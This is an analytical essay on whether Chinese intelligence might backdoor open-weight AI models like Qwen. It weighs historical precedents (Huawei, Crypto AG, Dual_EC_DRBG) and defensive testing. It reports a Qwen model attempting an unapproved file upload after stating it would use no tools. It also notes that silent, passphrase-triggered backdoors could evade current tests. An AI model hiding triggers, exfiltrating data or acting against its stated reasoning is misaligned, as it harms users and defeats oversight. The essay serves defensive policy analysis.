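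Old models also spread into places that nobody has recorded. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee point out that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. This unrecorded use prolongs a backdoor's useful life, but it would also make the scandal worse, because many companies would learn of the backdoor and be unable to tell whether they had it.

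### How Beijing might read the findings so far

It is unclear what Chinese intelligence officials have concluded from the disputes over Qwen, but they could take the Cohere episode as evidence either for or against the likelihood that a backdoor would be found and blamed on the state.

The Qwen3.8 case suggests that exposure is survivable. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), summarising TechCrunch's reporting, says Cohere's post raised fears of espionage that researchers "quickly dismissed". The dispute soon shifted to Cohere's own methods. At one point in its follow-up test, supplying a little more of the network command raised the share of replies containing a web address from 4% to 92%, which shows how strongly the set-up could influence the model. An early sceptic who read the raw records concluded that Qwen could invent suspicious addresses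 but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. When Cornelißen wrote about the case the next day, Alibaba had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register, and outsiders were already supplying much of its defence.

A more cautious official would notice how quickly Cohere found the behaviour. Alibaba released the model on 24 August. By 26 October, nine weeks later, Cohere, an outside company, had noticed the extremely rare behaviour, traced it and published its records for others to check. But Cohere noticed it only because the sandbox logged the blocked upload, so the lesson might be to choose a backdoor that sends nothing out.

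Official restrictions are harder to interpret. In the week before Cohere's post, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. The order was not a response to the post and concerned a different company. Officials in Beijing may see it as another sign that good behaviour brings little benefit. They might equally conclude that if suspicion alone can lead to a government-wide order, proof would lead to far broader restrictions.

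No government has yet had to react to a backdoor that everyone agreed was real and Chinese, so Beijing has seen how foreigners treat ambiguous faults but knows very little about how they would treat a proven backdoor. An intelligence service that expected the same reaction to both would underestimate L, its loss after a proven case, and might plant a backdoor that an accurate calculation would have ruled out.

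### Testing instead of judging motive

Thorbecke thinks buyers should test the models rather than guess what Beijing wants. Thorbecke argues that national origin is a poor guide to reliability, and that buyers should demand as much proof of trustworthiness from Anthropic as from DeepSeek. The results in the table support part of this. A buyer who judged only by country would have treated Kimi and Qwen alike, although Booz Allen found a large effect in one and none in the other.

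Booz Allen draws the opposite conclusion from its own tests. It wants the US government to block Chinese models by default in government systems and critical infrastructure, because nobody can prove them trustworthy. Taken literally, that standard would also exclude American models, since no test can prove that they hide nothing. Singling out Chinese models makes sense only if one assumes that their developers are more likely to have something to hide. The recommendation therefore depends on a judgement about motive, though Booz Allen presents it as a matter of testing.

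Thorbecke's approach also needs such a judgement, unless the tests are very good. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model contains a backdoor. If the available tests would catch 90% of backdoors, a clean result reduces that chance to about 0.5%, and the buyer hardly needs to consider Beijing's motives. If they would catch only 20%, a clean result reduces it to about 4%, so the buyer is still relying mostly on the original estimate, which came from a guess about motive.

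Current tests probably catch most crude backdoors but few sophisticated ones, so how far a buyer can rely on them depends on who might want to attack. A hotel chain can reasonably rely on these tests alone for a customer-service model, but a defence contractor has to consider an opponent who knows the tests and has designed a backdoor to evade them. The House committees similarly warn in their November report that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Each new or retrained version also needs to be tested again.

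Buyers can rely less on tests and on judgments about motives if they limit what a model can do. Cornelißen argues that whether the upload attempt was deliberate hardly matters to anyone running Qwen, because no agent should be able to reach an unapproved address, whichever company made it. Cornelißen recommends blocking outgoing traffic by default, keeping real passwords out of test environments, and logging the commands an agent tries to run, including blocked ones. Reading the model's stated reasoning can't replace these measures, because Qwen wrote that it would use no tools just before it used one.

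These precautions stop a model from sending files away, but they don't protect against a flaw in code that the customer later puts on the internet. To find such a flaw, the customer has to attack the finished program, as Hirundo did, before somebody else does. This testing finds flaws whether they came from a spy, a side effect of training or an ordinary mistake, but only the kinds that the testers know how to exploit.

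## How governments have treated the credibility of their own technology firms

Other governments have had the chance to spy through products that foreigners trusted, and some of what they did is now public. The products were telephone equipment, cipher machines, routers and an encryption standard, none of which closely resembles an AI model. But in each case spying could yield secrets but risked the supplier's reputation, and in two of them Western agencies chose to spy.

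### Huawei

Huawei is the closest Chinese precedent. As with the AI labs, the state promotes its success abroad and subjects it to the same intelligence law. Huawei has sold equipment around the world for more than two decades, so outsiders have had plenty of time to find a backdoor.

Sources disagree about whether anyone has found a backdoor. Remler writes of "extensive evidence of technical backdoors" in Huawei's hardware and software, and treats it as a preview of what could happen with AI. Sharma holds that nobody has publicly confirmed a case of state espionage through a backdoor. Both could be right, because a backdoor can exist without any spy having used it. But Remler's evidence is weaker than the wording suggests, since two of the three sources cited count against the claim.

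The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre is a laboratory in Oxfordshire that belongs to Huawei, but its staff have high-level British security clearance and examine the company's products for the government. Its oversight board reported in 2019 that they had found flaws an attacker could use to shut down a telephone network. According to Fortune (2019), British officials did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the flaws.

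The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) repeats that judgement. The centre had about 40 staff and evaluated 42 products in 2019. It found default passwords, weak cryptography and memory errors that an attacker could reach from outside. The code in one product was so poor that the government's cyber security agency made Huawei rewrite it. Huawei had already fixed that product's most urgent flaws, but introduced another major one while doing so. The agency blamed the flaws on poor engineering, warned that "a range of actors" could exploit them, and knew of no case in Britain where anyone had.

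The second source, SecurityWeek's December 2018 news story *'No Evidence' of Huawei Spying, Says German IT Watchdog*, is an odd one for a claim of extensive evidence. In it, the head of Germany's IT security agency says that banning Huawei would require proof, which his agency did not have.

Only the third, a June 2020 order by America's Federal Communications Commission, mentions backdoors. It cites the security company Finite State, which had found hundreds of weaknesses in Huawei's software, including possible backdoors that would let someone who knew the software log in. It also cites flaws that Vodafone found in Huawei equipment from 2011 onwards, although Vodafone saw no sign that anyone had used them. The commission mainly argued that Huawei's equipment was a threat because the company could not refuse an order from Beijing. It inferred this from Chinese law and politics, and did not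 identify a backdoor that Beijing had ordered or used.

Other allegations are more serious. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China had built the headquarters as a gift, and Huawei had supplied much of its technology. In December 2021 Bloomberg reported that Australian intelligence had found malicious code in a 2012 Huawei software update. Former officials said the code had copied a telephone company's traffic to China and then deleted itself. China and Huawei denied both stories, and neither the African Union nor the Australian government has publicly confirmed them.

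If Le Monde was right, Beijing risked its credibility for intelligence by bugging one of its most prominent gifts to Africa. A backdoor in Qwen would involve a similar trade-off. The response would also have encouraged Beijing, because African Union leaders dismissed the report and the organisation signed a new cooperation agreement with Huawei the following year. A planner in Beijing could conclude that a government with few alternatives will overlook even serious allegations of spying.

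### The router implants of August 2026

In August 2026 the American security company VulnCheck found a built-in remote-control channel in 20 router models made by Shenzhen Zhibotong Electronics, a Chinese company that sells routers under the name Zbtlink and builds them for other brands. *ENDLESSDOORS Is Phoning Home. Pick Up*, by VulnCheck's technology chief, Jacob Baines, describes a program disguised with the name of a routine part of the operating system. The program contacted a server and carried out any command it received, with full control of the router.

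Baines bought one of the routers, impersonated the server and took control within seconds. The program never checked where its commands came from, so anyone who could intercept the connection could do the same.

Baines thinks the manufacturer put the program there on purpose, because the company's own start-up script launched it. Zbtlink suspended sales and said it used the program only for after-sales support when customers asked, according to Reuters reporter Vicens. Baines replied that this did not explain why the program was disguised. DW's *Router's 'backdoor' to China raises cybersecurity concerns* (2026) found no public evidence that anyone had used the program against customers, and experts disagreed about whether it was intentional.

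None of these accounts implicates the Chinese state. Several of the control servers were on Alibaba's cloud, but anyone can rent space there, and one was hosted by Vultr, an American company. The program's lack of security also makes an intelligence operation less likely, since a careful intelligence service would not want rivals to be able to take over its routers.

VulnCheck's next discovery looks even less like espionage against foreigners. *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain* (Baines, 2026) reports two older implants in a Zbtlink-made router with software from 2019. One contained a fixed key that appears to refer to MoreQuick, the Chinese firm that developed the software. The company found 203 devices in 22 countries where this implant still responded. When VulnCheck took over a forgotten control address hidden in the software, hundreds of routers made contact, almost all of them in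 China.

Beijing had little reputation to protect here, because few foreigners have heard of Zbtlink. Unitree is closer to a national champion, and its founder attended Xi's meeting with leading entrepreneurs in February 2025. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that two researchers found an apparent backdoor in Unitree's Go1 robot dogs that could be used to spy on their owners. It too was open to anyone, which suggests carelessness more than espionage.

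The routers are better evidence of how quickly a backdoor would be exposed. Zbtlink had offered the affected software for public download on its website, and the version numbers suggest the oldest file dates from September 2020. Baines calls the implant easy to find "once you know it's there", yet nearly six years passed before VulnCheck published its discovery. Public availability did not lead to quick exposure, even though the implant was crude and ordinary software is much easier to analyse than a model's weights. But far fewer people had reason to examine these routers than to examine Qwen.

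### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it for about $5.75 million. Greg Miller of The Washington Post revealed the purchase in February 2020 with the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF. They had obtained the CIA's internal history of the operation and recollections the BND had gathered from its officers.

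The agencies had the machines' ciphers weakened so they could read customers' messages. At times in the 1980s, Crypto's machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that American codebreakers deciphered. An American cryptologist designed one weakness to escape ordinary statistical tests and to look like human error if anyone noticed it. Most employees did not know the ciphers had been weakened. When a talented engineer joined the company in 1978 and began to find problems with the ciphers, American officials worried that she was too clever to remain unaware.

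Both agencies knew they risked exposure, but they eventually disagreed about whether to accept that risk. In 1992 Iran arrested one of Crypto's salesmen, who knew nothing of the arrangement, and held him for nine months. He later told his story to journalists. The BND decided the political risk had become too great and sold its share to the CIA in 1993, and the CIA continued the operation until 2018. Suspicion of Crypto led several governments to cancel or suspend contracts, but Iran soon started buying again.

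The secrets were extraordinarily valuable, which helps explain why the CIA persisted, but the agency was also risking someone else's reputation. Customers trusted Crypto AG partly because Switzerland was neutral, so the scandal hurt Switzerland's reputation more than any American company's. In that respect, the operation was more like Chinese intelligence poisoning an American model than putting a backdoor in a Chinese one such as Qwen.

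Switzerland's conduct is a better parallel. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in November 2020 that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company, and had later benefited from the weakened ciphers. The service had largely kept this from ministers, so it accepted a risk to Switzerland's reputation while the politicians responsible for that reputation had little chance to object. China's ministries of commerce and industry could have just as little chance to object if an intelligence agency backdoored a Chinese lab's models.

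### A random-number standard with a possible secret key

The other Western case put an American reputation at risk. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the National Security Agency (NSA) had helped to write. Encryption software uses random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages.

The generator works with a secret internal number, s, and two published points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. At each step it multiplies Q by s to produce its output, and P by s to produce its next secret number, using one coordinate of the resulting point each time. Suppose that whoever chose P and Q knew a number e for which P = eQ. That person could take the output point, sQ, and calculate

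e × (sQ) = s × (eQ) = sP.

This gives the generator's next secret number, which determines every later output. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, but that leaves only 65,536 possibilities to try. Nobody else could realistically work out e from P and Q.

In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed at a cryptography conference that a secret key could exist, but could not show that anyone had it. The standard stayed in force for another six years. In September 2013 The New York Times, using documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the agency had written the standard with a weakness in it. NIST then told people to stop using the generator. Three months later Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the American security company RSA $10 million to make it the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly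 weakened anything.

The NSA has never published its reasons, but officials may have thought they were exposing American customers only to the NSA, since only someone who knew e could use the weakness. However, the American company Juniper had built the generator into its firewalls, and in 2012 hackers replaced its value of Q with one of their own. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the hackers were Chinese. Chinese intelligence therefore has reason to know that another state can take over a backdoor.

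Officials also did not act on a clear warning in 2007. Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, wrote in 2015 that the agency should have dropped the generator as soon as outsiders discovered the possible trapdoor, and called its failure to do so "regrettable". He did not admit that the NSA held a key.

The damage reached American diplomacy on technical standards, an area where Beijing wants more influence. Reuters reported in 2017, four years after the leak, that experts from Germany, Japan, Israel and other friendly countries had opposed two new NSA ciphers at the international standards body ISO, partly because Dual_EC_DRBG still made them suspicious.

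### How Washington weighs secrets against industry

Around 2010, the US government began using the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a software flaw or keep it for spying. The White House published the rules for this process in November 2017.

The agency that finds a flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other members. The ten members include the CIA and the departments of State, Commerce and Homeland Security. Any member can object to the proposed decision. If they cannot agree, a board votes, and the losing side can appeal to the National Security Council.

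Under the rules, members must consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how valuable the flaw is for intelligence, and whether a fix would protect most users. They must also consider what would happen to the government's relations with industry and with other countries if people learned that it had known about the flaw. These questions correspond roughly to V, p and L in the formula for Beijing's choice, though the rules do not assign numbers to them.

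The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its own review. That figure doesn't show how important the other 9% were. According to The Washington Post, the agency used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years while officials argued about whether it was too dangerous to keep. It warned Microsoft only after somebody had stolen the tool that exploited the flaw. North Korean and Russian hackers then used the tool in two of the most destructive cyberattacks of 2017.

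The process was also designed for flaws that agencies find rather than plant. In October 2020 Reuters reported that the NSA had adopted separate internal rules for backdoors after the Snowden leaks. Former officials said the agency now had to weigh the possible fallout beforehand and arrange for a warning if an adversary discovered the backdoor. So even after a major scandal, Washington appears to have kept the practice and regulated it.

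A similar procedure in China would give the Ministry of Commerce a chance to speak for the labs. But the US Commerce Department takes part without having a veto, and a Chinese version would probably favour the security services at least as much. The main benefit would be that someone had to write down the possible loss before an operation began.

### Beijing's own position on backdoors

China has publicly opposed backdoors since at least September 2020, when its foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced a Global Initiative on Data Security. Under the initiative, technology companies should not install backdoors that illegally obtain users' data or control their systems, and governments should not obtain data located in other countries through companies without those countries' permission. The Arab League endorsed a joint version in 2021, and five Central Asian governments did so in 2022.

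The wording leaves room for exceptions. The passage on backdoors addresses companies, not the governments that might give them orders, and the word "illegally" leaves unclear whose law applies. A lab that helped Chinese intelligence under Article 7 could claim to be obeying the law. The initiative is not a treaty and provides for no inspections or penalties.

Beijing has since accused American companies of conduct that it asks its own companies to avoid. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. Only two weeks earlier, Washington had agreed to let sales resume. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in advanced chips, as well as experts' statements that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It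 published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

The July 2026 warning about Claude Code was more specific. The industry ministry told users of versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 to uninstall them or upgrade, according to The Next Web's *China and the US are now warning against each other's AI*. The advice to upgrade implies that the ministry considered the later versions acceptable, which is how one would normally treat a software flaw, not a company believed to be working for foreign spies. But the ministry called the problem a "security back-door", and the warning came shortly after Anthropic accused Alibaba of trying to copy its models.

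These statements would make exposure more embarrassing for Beijing. Arab and Central Asian governments could cite Beijing's own initiative against it, and Washington would certainly bring up Beijing's statements about Nvidia. But the American record suggests that such embarrassment is a weak restraint. In October 2012, the House Intelligence Committee warned American companies not to buy from Huawei because China might use its equipment for spying. The CIA then owned Crypto AG, and the NSA was still supporting Dual_EC_DRBG.

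### How far the precedents apply to open models

The cases differ most in how long it took to get from suspicion to good evidence of a state's involvement.

| Case | Whose reputation was at risk | Serious public suspicion | Strong public evidence of a state's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Mainly Switzerland's | By the mid-1990s | 2020, 50 years after the purchase |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | America's | 2007, a year after publication | 2013, through leaked documents |
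| Huawei equipment | China's | By 2012 | None confirmed |
| Zbtlink routers | China's, to a small extent | 2026 | None |

The table contains only operations and suspicions that became public. Suppose governments planted 20 backdoors in trusted products and outsiders discovered four. Someone who studied only those four would conclude that such operations are always exposed, although 16 stayed secret. Decisions not to plant a backdoor are even harder to see, because an agency that considers one and drops the idea leaves nothing to find. The public record therefore cannot show how often governments plant backdoors or decide against it.

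The NSA case shows that a large stake in the credibility of its technology firms is not enough to stop a government from planting backdoors. In 2006, American companies dominated the world's software, and the US government had at least as much to lose from distrust of American technology as China now has from distrust of Qwen. The NSA apparently planted a backdoor anyway. If it expected a gain of 10 and a possible loss of 1,000, it would have broken even at a 1% chance of exposure and attribution, and a confident planner might have thought the real chance was lower.

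Dual_EC_DRBG is also the best guide to what public inspection can achieve. Huawei's British inspectors had to establish that the code they examined was the code running in the networks, and after nine years they had done so for only eight versions of its products. With an open-weight model, anyone can check in minutes that two copies are identical, so testers everywhere can work on the same file. But the random-number standard was completely public too. Experts found the suspicious feature within about a year but could not prove it was a backdoor, because the proof would have been a number that only the designer knew. A model with a secret passphrase as its trigger would be even harder to assess, because a model has no short formula in which an expert could spot a backdoor.

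In both Western cases, the strongest evidence came from inside the agencies, through the CIA's own history and Snowden's documents. Chinese agencies face less scrutiny from journalists and parliaments, but information about their work can still leak. In February 2024 someone published hundreds of internal files from I-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked foreign governments for the police and intelligence services. For a Chinese official planning a backdoor, a disgruntled employee might be a greater risk than anyone testing the model.
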